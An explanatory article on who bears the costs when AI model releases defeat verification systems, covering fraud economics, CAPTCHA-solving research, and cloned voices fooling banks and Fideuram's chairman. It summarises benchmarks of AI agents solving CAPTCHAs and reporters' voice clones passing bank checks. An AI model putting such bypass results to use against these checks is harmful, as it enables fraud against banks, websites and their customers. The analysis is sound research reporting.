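# Who Bears the Cost When a General-Purpose AI Model Release Breaks Verification Systems

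## What is a verification system, and how can a new AI model break one?

A verification system is any procedure that decides whether a person, document, recording or claim is genuine. Some run automatically. Websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to tell human visitors from software, and banks use voice authentication to confirm a caller's identity by comparing the voice with a stored mathematical profile. Others rely on human judgement, as when a clerk checks a passport, a claims handler examines photographs of a dented car, or a judge listens to a recording. Banks, insurers, websites and courts depend on these procedures, and they adopted most of them when making a convincing fake took skill, equipment or a lot of time.

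General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have made many fakes cheap to produce. The same model that drafts letters and touches up holiday photographs for paying customers can write a fraudster's script or alter a receipt. Developers usually don't have any particular bank's identity check in mind. But when a release defeats such a check, the developer keeps the revenue from the model, while banks, insurers, their customers and sometimes strangers bear the losses and pay for a replacement. How those costs are divided depends first on what a check does and how it stops working.

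### Why a check deters fraud

Very few checks detect genuineness directly. Most look for something that a genuine person has anyway and that an impostor would have to spend money to imitate, such as a printed card with security features or a familiar voice. A check of this kind keeps fraudsters away as long as an attempt costs more than it earns on average. If c is the cost of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds and G the gain from a success, the fraudster stays away while

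c > p × G

If a successful forgery gains a fraudster $2,000 and 2% of attempts succeed, the average attempt brings in 0.02 × $2,000, or $40. If each forgery costs $60, the fraudster loses $20 on the average attempt and has no reason to try. If a new model cuts the cost to $1, the average attempt earns $39. The check still stops 98 of every 100 forgeries, so an audit of its accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though it no longer deters fraudsters.

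To restore deterrence through accuracy alone, the firm would have to let through fewer than one forgery in 2,000, whereas before, fewer than one in 50 was enough. It could instead shrink G, say by capping withdrawals from new accounts, or raise c again by asking for something that is still expensive to fake. Each remedy also burdens honest customers.

Lower costs also let fraudsters try more often. When an attempt cost $60 and had a 2% chance of success, a fraudster with $60 could try once. At $1 per attempt, the same money covers sixty tries, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%, if the attempts are independent and the firm notices no pattern. Firms do notice patterns, so the true figure would be lower. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI and the loss of trust in information, makes the same point, which it calls "cost collapse": work that used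 to need a video editor or a voice actor now needs a prompt, so more people can attempt it and repeat it until the result looks right.

The cost c should also include the fraudster's time and the risk of arrest, which a model lowers less than it lowers the cost of the forgery itself. A model can also raise p, the chance of success. If p rose from 2% to 4%, an attempt would be worth $80, and even the $60 forgery would be profitable. INTERPOL (2026) estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, but that ratio doesn't show whether costs fell, success rates rose, or fraudsters with better targets adopted AI first.

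### Three ways a check fails

AI-generated fakes sometimes pass automated checks. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats from generative AI, gives error rates of up to 23% for current voice verification systems facing high-quality synthetic speech, though a bank with a better system or a further check would do better. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) finds that models imitate the general look of a document but miss the texture and material details that forensic examiners rely on. These forgeries are still a danger at verification platforms that seem to check mostly the general look. The same forgery can therefore fail at one firm and succeed at another, so it makes little sense to say that a model can or can't "break identity checks" without naming the check.

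In other cases the fake only has to persuade a person. A finance clerk who sends money because they recognise the chief executive's voice on the phone is using an informal verification system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite one study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, and another in which people misidentified a model's text as human-written 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that participants in a Microsoft study correctly identified AI-generated images 62% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. The survey adds that staff were trained for years to look for spelling mistakes and clumsy phrasing, which fraudsters with a language model no longer make. None of these percentages is a value for p, because volunteers in an experiment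 have little at stake, and a clerk may have to call back on a known number before paying.

A check can also fail because reviewers have too much to examine. Suppose an insurer's reviewers can examine 200 claims a day and receive 180. If easily generated text and images bring in another 400 plausible claims a day, the reviewers can let the queue grow by 380 a day, which makes honest claimants wait, or give each claim about a third of the usual time, which lets more false claims through even though no individual fake is any good. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which collects complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes investment scammers using AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its target.

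### The parties and the costs

A typical case has five parties. The developer trains the model and sells access to it or gives it away. The fraudster uses the model. A verification vendor sells the check. A relying firm, such as a bank or an insurer, buys the check and acts on the result. The customer is the honest person whose money, name or application is at stake. Contracts link the vendor, firm and customer and address who bears the cost of a mistake. The developer is usually not a party to those contracts.

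Stolen money is the most visible cost. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults partly funded by banks and technology companies, found a median loss of $500 per scam. The mean was $5,578 because a few losses were very large. In two-thirds of cases, the victim recovered nothing.

Replacing the check also costs money, because the firm has to buy a new system, retrain staff and move its customers across. It may have to do this before any fraudster has succeeded, since waiting for the losses would be worse. The new system may also work less well than expected. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which deepfake detection tools did about 50% worse on fakes in circulation than on the benchmarks developers usually test them with, so a firm that chooses a system by its benchmark score may well have to pay for another replacement.

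A firm harms honest people whenever it wrongly refuses or delays them. If a bank responded to better fakes by tightening its check, and the share of genuine applicants it turned away rose from, say, 1% to 3%, another 2,000 of every 100,000 genuine applicants would go without an account. Fraud statistics would not include them, because nobody defrauded them.

Finally, people lose trust in genuine evidence. Once anyone can say that a recording might be synthetic, someone with a genuine recording has to do more to prove it is real. Something similar happens in commerce. Gallup interviewed a woman who had lost money to a fraudulent advertisement. She later found the jewellery she wanted for her daughter on another site but was afraid to buy it. If that seller was honest, the scam cost the seller a sale.

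Money is the only one of these that anyone measures with much regularity. Randall (2026), in *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost*, reports that each dollar of fraud now costs American financial firms $5.47, up from $4.00, so the stolen dollar is less than a fifth of the total. Although the headline links the figure to AI, the article applies it to all fraud, and it covers only firms' costs. Victims can also face costs that repayment doesn't remove. In Gallup's survey, 38% of households that recovered everything still described the scam as a moderate or severe financial hardship.

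### Why these costs are externalities

An externality is a cost that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. Here, the developer decides when to release a model and with what safeguards. A bank that must retire its voice check has no say in that decision, and neither does a customer whose account an impostor empties. The developer's income does not fall when the bank pays for a new system, so apart from legal and reputational risks, the developer has no financial reason to wait, warn the bank or spend more on safeguards.

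Real cases are less clear than the definition suggests. Banks use general-purpose models too, and some may gain more from a release than they lose, though that does little for customers who lose their savings. A firm that keeps using a check long after everyone knows it is weak also imposes costs on its customers. The party that caused the externality may not be the one that could have prevented the loss most cheaply, which economists call the least-cost avoider.

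A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard or close an account once it sees fraud. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot withdraw it, watch its use, or stop the cost later if it turns out to be larger than expected. Bengio and colleagues point out that safeguards on such models are much easier to remove, and that although websites hosting the files can take them down, which deters casual users, determined users will still find copies. They also list benefits of open-weight models, including cheaper research and adaptation to neglected languages.

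### What one release adds

Fraud predates these models, so attributing every fraud that uses a model to its release would overstate the release's effect. The loss due to a release is the loss that occurs with it minus the loss that would have occurred anyway with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) builds a framework on this difference, which it calls marginal risk. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) lists the framework's six steps: name the threat, estimate the risk that exists without the model, account for the defences that exist without it, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defenders can meet that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainty.

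The earlier example shows why the baseline matters. If a tool already on sale could make the forgery for $5, fraudsters were earning an average of $35 per attempt before the new model arrived. A model that cuts the cost to $1 adds $4 to their profit per attempt. It may lead to some extra fraud, by new and existing fraudsters, but most of the losses were already happening. If the cheapest earlier forgery instead cost $60, the same model makes an unprofitable fraud profitable, and nearly all of the loss is due to the model.

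This way of counting gives odd answers when releases come in quick succession. Suppose four successive models make the forgery for $60, $50, $41 and $39, and the fraud is profitable only below $40. Measured release by release, the fourth developer is responsible for all of the loss and the others for none, although the fourth made the smallest improvement. If two developers release $1 models in the same week, removing either one would change almost nothing, so neither seems to add any loss. Bengio and colleagues raise a version of this worry when they warn that increases that each look acceptable can compound into a large one. A claimant who has to prove causation in court would face the same problem.

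The added risk from AI is also hard to measure. Kapoor and Bommasani concluded in early 2024 that existing research was not enough to characterise the marginal risk of open models for the kinds of misuse they examined. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still found the data on AI-enabled crime too limited to say how much AI raises the overall risk.

### How much fraud is AI-enabled?

The FBI has the most specific official count. In 2025, its Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that it labelled "AI Related", with losses of $893 million, a little over 4% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, which is fraud by email in the name of a company or its managers, accounted for about $30 million, roughly 1% of all losses from that type of fraud.

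The label means only that the complaint mentions AI, so a complaint about a fake fund that promised AI-driven trading would count even if the fraudster never used a model. The label also misses cases, because many victims never learn that a voice or photograph was synthetic. The FBI thinks the undercount is considerable, citing the gap between the $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall. That inference is weak, because the gap would look the same if most investment scams still used no AI.

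Larger figures are not based on better information about AI. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans actually lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, including $6.3 billion in AI-enabled losses, according to beSpacific's summary, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). It based the estimate on complaints to the FBI. Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's equivalents, including its AI figure of $893 million, so the $6.3 billion appears to be the FBI's number scaled up for under-reporting. If so, it has the same problems with the label.

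Gallup independently surveyed a representative sample and estimated that scams cost Americans about $68 billion in 2025. Of the scams that respondents described, 12% involved AI or a deepfake, as far as they knew. Only about one in ten respondents reported a scam in their household, so the 12% is based on roughly sixty accounts. Multiplying it by $68 billion would assume that scams with AI cost the same on average as scams without, which nobody has shown. Gallup also left out identity theft and card fraud unless the fraudster had tricked the victim personally, so the survey provides a lot of evidence about fakes that persuade people but almost none about fakes that get past machines.

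A total for all fraud can easily be mistaken for a total for AI fraud. The OECD's *AI-Driven Payment Fraud Causes Major Financial Losses in Europe*, an incident database entry, attributes nearly €1.2 billion of European payment fraud in 2024 to AI. Its summary is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views. The Banque de France's *Annual Report of the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means 2024* (2025) also gives just under €1.2 billion, but for all payment fraud in France, and describes the total as stable since 2022. The OECD entry most likely mislabelled the French total. For the whole European Economic Area, The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses* reports €4.2 billion of payment fraud in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023, at a steady rate of about 0.002% of the value of transactions. Because that rate is rounded to one significant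 digit, it could have risen by a fair amount without the reported figure changing.

The most widely cited global figure, $442 billion for 2025, comes from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and also covers fraud of every kind. INTERPOL repeated the figure and called it "one estimate", according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*.

The more telling change may be in the types of fraud. Banque de France (2026) reports that fraud by manipulating the victim rose 34% in 2025 to €516 million, or 41.6% of all payment fraud in France. That implies a total of about €1.24 billion, not much above the year before, so other kinds of fraud must have fallen. This is roughly what one would expect if machines were resisting fraud better than people. But in the most common form of manipulation, a caller pretends to be the victim's bank adviser, which fraudsters were already doing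 before they had AI models to help them.

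## Who paid when AI learned to solve CAPTCHAs?

Fraud totals barely reflect CAPTCHA failures, because a program that opens a thousand email accounts takes no money directly from anyone. The harm includes spam, fake reviews and the seconds that honest visitors spend proving they are human. But researchers have measured CAPTCHAs for more than twenty years, so we can follow the test from its invention to its failure and see who bore the harm.

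### The 2003 proposal

*CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, defined the test as a program that can generate and grade puzzles that most people pass and current computer programs fail. They had in mind incidents like one in November 1999, when the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science and students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs, known as bots, to vote in it. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

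The proposal's logic came from cryptography. Just as much encryption is safe only until somebody can factor very large numbers quickly, a CAPTCHA is safe only until somebody can solve some problem in AI, such as reading distorted text. Under the formal definition, most people must pass the test with high probability, and it must be possible to turn any program that passes often enough into a solution to a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. The proposers called this win-win, because either the test keeps telling people from programs or somebody has solved a useful AI problem.

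Both outcomes may well be good for the world, but the second, in which the CAPTCHA is broken, is bad for the website, which gets the spam while whoever solved the problem keeps the solution. Von Ahn and colleagues answered that the site could switch to a different puzzle. Unlike a broken cipher, which exposes old secrets, a broken CAPTCHA does no harm to accounts opened before it broke. A site could also repeat the test. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring two puzzles in a row cuts that to 1%, but each repetition takes more of honest visitors' time and gives them another chance to fail.

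### Solving services turned the test into a fee

Spammers could get past CAPTCHAs without better AI by paying people to solve them. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought solutions from eight such services for up to four months each and reported the results in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles and typically got 80% to 90% of them right, with a median response time of 14 seconds. Advertised pay for workers fell from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to a common rate of $0.75 by 2010, as the services recruited in Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam.

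A CAPTCHA therefore added between a tenth of a cent and two cents to the cost of each bogus account. That amount, c in the deterrence inequality, kept out only people who expected to earn less than that from an account. It might still deter a spammer who needs ten million accounts to make a small profit, because the CAPTCHAs would cost at least $10,000.

Software solvers did badly in this market, for the reason von Ahn and colleagues had given. The operator of one solving service, who had tried automation, called it "a big waste of time". Motoyama and colleagues gave the example of a solver that costs $10,000 to develop and gets 30% of puzzles right. It would have to produce 20 million correct answers before it was cheaper than workers at $0.50 per thousand, and the site would probably notice and change the puzzle long before then. In December 2009 a programmer released a solver for reCAPTCHA,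 the CAPTCHA service that Google had just bought. It solved 18% of the puzzles then in use, and reCAPTCHA changed them within about six weeks.

### Specialised programs catch up with people

That balance depended on programs being worse than people at the puzzles and expensive to adapt, but the first condition stopped holding early. By 2014, programs could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy. Google had begun moving to photographs in 2012, and in 2014 it introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which pairs a checkbox with an analysis of the visitor's behaviour and shows picture puzzles to visitors who don't pass. By 2016, researchers had written programs that solved the picture puzzles about 70% of the time.

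Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds then in use and compared their results with the best published results for bots. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were 50% to 84% accurate, while a bot took under a second and was 99.8% accurate. On reCAPTCHA's picture puzzles, people were 81% accurate and bots 85%. The comparison is inexact because the bot figures came from earlier papers with different conditions, and human accuracy on distorted text was measured only by whether people who saw the same image agreed. Even so, requiring several correct answers was no longer a remedy, since at those rates a site that demanded three correct picture puzzles in a row would admit 61% of bots and 53% of people.

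In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved 100% of reCAPTCHA v2's puzzles and found no significant difference in how many puzzles bots and people had to solve before the system accepted them. This was a large improvement on earlier bots, but the solver was still specialised. For the most common kind of grid, they had trained an existing image-recognition model on about 14,000 labelled pictures of 13 kinds of object. If Google had switched to other objects, someone would have had to collect new pictures and retrain the model.

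### What general-purpose models changed

General-purpose models removed most of that retraining work. The 2025 paper *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* describes Halligan, a solver that Teoh, Lin and colleagues built on a commercial model that can interpret images as well as text, without adapting it to any particular puzzle. Halligan solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types, and then 70.6% of the unfamiliar ones it received over 30 days inside human solving services. A vendor could still switch puzzles cheaply, but the same model would probably solve a fair share of the new ones on the first day.

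Some puzzles were much harder for AI models than others. In *COGNITION*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 378 puzzles of 18 types. Given the instructions a human visitor would see, the models solved an average of 42.3% on the first try. Success rates were above 40% on eleven types, and a bot with a 40% success rate has a 78% chance of passing within three tries. Rates stayed below 20% on six types, including counting dice, placing a dot at the end of a path and clicking icons in order. Wang and colleagues also redesigned one easy puzzle to be more like these, which cut the strongest models' success rate from over 95% to 0%.

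I would not expect that kind of gain to last very long.

Each of the six hard types has only about 21 puzzles, and GPT-5's score on one of them went from 0% to 50% in a variant of the same test. GPT-5 scored 10% on the icon-ordering puzzles. The following year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.5% on a similar kind of puzzle in a different benchmark.

A model also has to act on the page before the puzzle expires. In late 2025, Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on reCAPTCHA v2 by giving them control of a web browser. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. GPT-5 did worse largely because it spent so long reasoning that the puzzles timed out. There were only 75 trials, so if each model had 25, Claude and Gemini were a single trial apart. Roundtable sells systems for proving that a user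 is human, so it benefits if CAPTCHAs look weak.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark with the icon puzzles, tested eight AI agents on ten families of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 90%. For eight of the families, the researchers then also required the clicks and drags that led to the answer to fit the way the puzzle is meant to be solved. With this requirement, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24% on those families, and the best score was 45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is decent evidence that a check on the process is harder to beat than a check on the answer. But the pages were simulations, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

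*« Je ne suis pas un robot »* (Lausson, 2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game made of deliberately infuriating CAPTCHAs. The OECD's incident database mistakenly described the game as the widely used CAPTCHA test. The game protects no website, so nobody lost anything when the model won. But the result does show that one model can solve a long run of different puzzles, which makes switching puzzles less useful as a defense.

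A result from the same month matters more to websites. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) ran two free open-weight models on an ordinary laptop and passed 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. Successful sessions took a median of 57 seconds. The models solved only 58% of single puzzles of one type and 43.5% of the other, but reCAPTCHA lets visitors try again and accepts some near misses. Sivakorn and Gottlieb reported the results to Google on 6 September and did not release the complete solver. They also tested Claude Sonnet 5, a paid model, on stored puzzles, which allows a rough comparison of prices.

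| Solver | Price per puzzle | Puzzles solved | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid workers, 2009–10 | 0.1 to 2 cents | about 80–90% | Motoyama and colleagues |
| Halligan, using a commercial model, 2025 | 2.4 cents | 60.7% | Teoh and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5, grid of nine separate pictures, 2026 | 15 cents | 95.5% | Sivakorn and Gottlieb |
| Claude Sonnet 5, one picture cut into 16 squares, 2026 | 27 cents | 50.5% | Sivakorn and Gottlieb |
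| Free open-weight models, 2026 | electricity only | 58% and 43.5% on the same two types | Sivakorn and Gottlieb |

The puzzles differ from row to row, so only the large gaps mean much. Surprisingly, a leading general-purpose model was the most expensive way to solve a CAPTCHA, at many times what workers charged in 2010. Wang and colleagues found much the same, with GPT-5 costing up to 10 cents per success on the easier types, against 0.5 to 2 cents for human services. The price dropped to almost nothing only with the two open-weight models. Researchers had published the designs of both by 2023, so the leading models of 2025 and 2026 added rather little to the threat against CAPTCHAs.

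### Users paid in time, then in privacy

In *Dazed & Confused*, Searles, Prapty and Tsudik (2023) estimated that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion in unpaid wages. They assumed 100 million puzzles a day, a figure from 2010. Five years of the original distorted text, at 9.8 seconds a puzzle, came to 497 million hours, and nine years of version 2, at 3.53 seconds, came to another 322 million. They valued each hour at $7.50; the federal minimum wage of $7.25 would give $5.9 billion. The 3.53 seconds came from their 13-month study of more than 3,600 users at a Californian university, who were mostly young and quick, so the true time is probably longer.

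People would have spent those hours solving CAPTCHAs even if no bot had ever passed, so the hours should not be attributed to AI. Better bots made that time less effective at keeping bots out. Some of the time also produced training data, because reCAPTCHA collected visitors' answers as labels for image-recognition systems, and so visitors helped in a small way to build the technology that would defeat the test.

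The time per visit seems to have gone down. In the university study, ticking the checkbox took 1.85 seconds on average and solving a picture puzzle took 10.4 seconds, and about four in five visitors saw only the checkbox. They could skip the puzzle because Google was judging them by other signals, and Plesner and colleagues found evidence that reCAPTCHA v2 relies heavily on cookies and browser history. Version 3, which Google introduced in 2018, works in the background and gives each visitor a score between 0.0 and 1.0. The site decides how to handle low scores, and may show those visitors a picture puzzle.

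These behavioural checks reduce users' privacy, and people who try to protect it spend more time on verification. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used fresh browsers with no history and no Google login, and reCAPTCHA showed them picture puzzles every time. Someone who clears their cookies or uses a library computer presumably gets similar treatment. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik concluded that reCAPTCHA's real purpose is to collect cookies and labelled pictures, and they valued the cookies at $888 billion. They counted a new cookie worth $2.70 for each of 329 billion sessions, although a regular visitor brings back the same cookie. Their evidence shows that Google benefits from the data but doesn't establish why it built the system.

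### Disabled and older users

Von Ahn and colleagues noted in 2003 that colour-blind people might fail some tests. For blind visitors, the usual alternative is a recording of spoken characters or words. An older study cited by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues found that people took 28.4 seconds on average to solve audio puzzles, almost three times as long as they took for distorted text. In 2017 researchers built a program that solved reCAPTCHA's audio version 85% of the time in about five seconds. The vendor must therefore either let bots in or make the recordings harder, which shuts out more blind people.

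Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues found that solving time also rose with age, by about 0.09 seconds per year, so a 70-year-old needs roughly 3.6 seconds more per puzzle than a 30-year-old. General-purpose models could in principle help people who find CAPTCHAs difficult. A blind person, for example, might reasonably want an AI agent to fill in a form, but a site that blocks all agents also blocks that person.

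### Site owners and vendors

Site owners lose out both when bots get in and when people give up. In a follow-up study by Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 174 of 574 participants, or 30%, left before finishing. They were paid small sums to solve ten puzzles each, so the result doesn't mean that a shop with one CAPTCHA at checkout would lose 30% of its customers. But participants who had to solve the puzzles while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to leave as those who had signed up only to solve CAPTCHAs, which suggests that people mind CAPTCHAs more when they are trying to do something else.

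Large sites have coped better than small ones. Motoyama and colleagues knew of well-run sites that kept a spare CAPTCHA ready, while software solvers kept working on sites that rarely changed theirs. A volunteer who runs a forum has no spare CAPTCHA and no security team, and may not learn that the current one has stopped working until the spam arrives.

Vendors had to replace a product, but they had a new one to sell. Roundtable is one of several firms that benefit when the old test fails. The replacement may not be safe either. In 2019, a year after reCAPTCHA version 3 appeared, researchers trained a program that got high scores from it 97% of the time.

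### Did anyone ask a developer to pay?

Ticketmaster sued RMG Technologies, which sold software for getting past its CAPTCHA. Motoyama and colleagues report that Ticketmaster won a default judgment by arguing that a CAPTCHA is an access control and that American copyright law forbids selling tools to circumvent one. A default judgment is a ruling against a party that didn't defend the case, so it is weak support for anyone else's claim.

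RMG also sold a single-purpose tool, unlike the developer of a general-purpose model. The research on CAPTCHAs covers solving rates, prices and delays, but not whether any website has sought payment from such a developer. If a site tried, the model's effect would have to be compared with that of paid workers, who were already solving CAPTCHAs for as little as a tenth of a cent each.

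## Who paid when cloned voices reached the banks?

Unlike a CAPTCHA, which only has to tell people from programs, a bank on the telephone has to tell one person from another, and several banks do this partly by voice. Software that copies a voice from a short recording threatens both the bank's voice-checking software and an employee's ability to recognize a caller. Journalists have fooled the software on their own accounts. The big thefts that newspapers reported in 2024 and 2026 relied on fooling employees.

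### How voice authentication works

Voice authentication starts with enrolment, when a customer repeats a phrase a few times or simply talks to the bank while software listens. The software turns the recording into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that describes the voice. This list is the voiceprint, and the bank stores it. On a later call the software makes a new list from the caller's speech and works out how well the two match. A common method treats the lists as arrows, a and b, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

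s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The similarity score s is close to 1 if the arrows point in almost the same direction and much lower if the voices have little in common. The bank sets a threshold, t, and accepts the caller if s ≥ t. Genuine callers never score exactly 1, because they catch colds and call from trains, so the bank has to set t below 1, which can also let in impostors with similar voices.

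Suppose a bank receives a million calls a month from customers and 1,000 from impostors speaking in their own voices. At one threshold it refuses 1% of the customers and admits 1% of the impostors, or 10,000 customers refused and 10 impostors admitted. At a stricter threshold it refuses 5% of the customers and admits 0.1% of the impostors, or 50,000 customers refused and one impostor admitted. The stricter threshold stops nine more impostors but sends 40,000 more customers to security questions or a queue for staff. Whether that is worth it depends on what callers can do once admitted. A bank that only reads out balances could reasonably choose a looser threshold than one that lets callers send money.

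A good clone upsets this trade-off because it scores in the same range as the customer's own voice. If clones passed 60% of the time at the looser setting and 45% at the stricter one, the bank would admit 600 or 450 of the 1,000 impostors, and a threshold high enough to stop nearly all of them would also reject a large share of customers. The bank then needs a further test, such as software that looks for traces of synthetic speech, which has its own threshold and errors. Customers can't help much either, since they can change a stolen password but not their voice, and recordings of anyone who has given a radio interview are already public.

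### Two journalists ring their own banks

In 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for the technology site Motherboard, cloned his own voice from about five minutes of speech, using a product from ElevenLabs, a synthetic voice company. According to IT Brew's *Voice generation AI blows through bank's voice ID security*, Lloyds Bank's telephone line accepted the clone after several attempts. The line otherwise required only a date of birth.

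In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, a 2024 BBC report, Shari Vahl described how a clone of her voice also got past the security checks at Santander and Halifax. An expert had made the clone from a radio interview, and colleagues in her office struggled to tell it from her real voice. It worked again when Vahl repeated the test at home with ordinary consumer equipment.

All three banks said voice recognition was more secure than traditional checks on what a customer knows. Lloyds and Halifax, which belong to the same group, each called it an "optional security measure", and Santander said it had seen no fraud resulting from its voice system.

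The comparison with older checks may well be right. Fraudsters buy stolen birthdays and mothers' maiden names in bulk, so a voice check that a clone sometimes passes could still stop more impostors than security questions do. Santander's statement that it had seen no fraud is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the bank's records would show a clone that passed as a correctly identified customer. The bank would find out only if the customer complained and somebody then worked out how the thief got in. Still, if thieves had emptied many accounts, the bank would probably have noticed the complaints.

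The tests are thin evidence about fraud. They cover only three accounts, too few to give a success rate, and both reporters were impersonating themselves and had their own personal details. Neither reporter describes trying to move money, which might have triggered more checks. Vahl also rang from her registered number, which Santander's system recognised before it asked for her voice, so a criminal would have needed her unlocked phone. That requirement matters a lot for deterrence, because even if a clone costs only a few dollars, a criminal would still have to steal each customer's phone, which is impractical across thousands of customers.

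Getting as far as Vahl did would still help a thief. She had recently interviewed a woman who believed a caller was from her bank because he knew about her transactions. A cloned voice could get a thief that sort of information. The victim would then make the payment herself, which can change who bears the loss under the payment rules.

Nobody lost money in these tests, so the cost they show is that of replacing the voice check. Security specialists Rick McElroy of VMware Carbon Black and Lisa O'Connor of Accenture told IT Brew that organisations should treat voice authentication as a dead technology. O'Connor said firms could still use it as one of several factors while they phase it out. OpenAI gave banks similar advice in 2024 when it previewed its voice-cloning model, Voice Engine, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the warning in 2025.

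### €95 million leaves Fideuram

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender, and manages about €450 billion for its clients. In February 2026 its chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows an investigation by the newspaper Corriere della Sera, reports that the message asked for urgent transfers to secure a deal abroad and alluded to technical problems that prevented Intesa from paying directly. The amount, close to €100 million, was normal for such a deal.

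Molesini then took a call from someone whose voice he recognised as that of a lawyer he knew, a senior partner at an international firm. The callers had copied the voice with AI, according to two sources quoted in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). The real lawyer knew nothing about it. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that emails then arrived that looked like the law firm's and listed the companies and accounts to pay. On the chairman's instructions, the finance director sent the money, mostly to China and Hong Kong. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that the transfers took place within a few hours, while La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the fraud to 23–25 February.

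Fideuram's internal controls then raised an alarm, and the bank contacted banks and authorities abroad. A Chinese bank blocked more than €40 million and returned it. Milan prosecutors, working with colleagues in Lisbon, traced another €13 million to a Portuguese bank, and a judge froze it in May, as Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) reports. The rest went through a chain of overseas accounts and into cryptocurrency.

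Reports of the final loss differ. Reuters gives about €53 million recovered and about €36 million missing, leaving €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. A second il Giornale article, *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), gives €59 million recovered, which would account for the full €95 million, but only if the Chinese bank blocked about €46 million. La Stampa puts the loss at €39.5 million. La Verità, in an extract carried by Zazoom's *Truffato l'ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), found a €38 million charge in Fideuram's half-year accounts under costs unrelated to ordinary business, up from zero a year earlier, and connects it with the fraud. A net loss of €36 million to €42 million fits all of these figures, though the money frozen in Portugal will reduce Fideuram's loss only if it is returned.

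Fideuram paid from its own treasury, so the loss falls on Intesa and its shareholders, not on the clients whose savings Fideuram manages. Intesa Sanpaolo's *Consolidated Results as at 30 June 2026* (2026) reports net income of €5.6 billion for the half-year, or about €31 million a day, so the fraud cost one to one and a half days' profit.

The fraud also affected people in ways that financial accounts don't show. Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, and the bank has reportedly taken no action against him, so outsiders can't tell how far the fraud contributed to his departure. The lawyer learned that strangers had used his voice and his firm's name to defraud a bank. Taxpayers fund the prosecutors, who are still requesting help from several countries. They are investigating one foreign national, though Sky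 TG24 cautions that the name may be a false identity.

### How much did the cloned voice add?

The chairman had a message, a call and emails that all seemed to confirm one another. One group was behind all three, so if each had a 10% chance of being fake, the chance that all were fake was closer to 10% than to the 0.1% it would have been if they were independent. Calling the lawyer on a number the bank already held would probably have exposed the fraud, since the group didn't control that number. The cloned voice probably did most of its damage by sounding familiar enough to make such a call seem unnecessary.

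However, impostors had defrauded Italian companies before without cloned voices. Il Giornale lists earlier frauds that took €5.5 million from Sisal, a gambling company, and €18 million from Maire Tecnimont, an engineering group, and it treats the cloned voice as the new element at Fideuram. Some executives would have believed the same story from a good mimic or from emails alone. Nobody can say whether the Fideuram executive would have, because he knew the lawyer personally.

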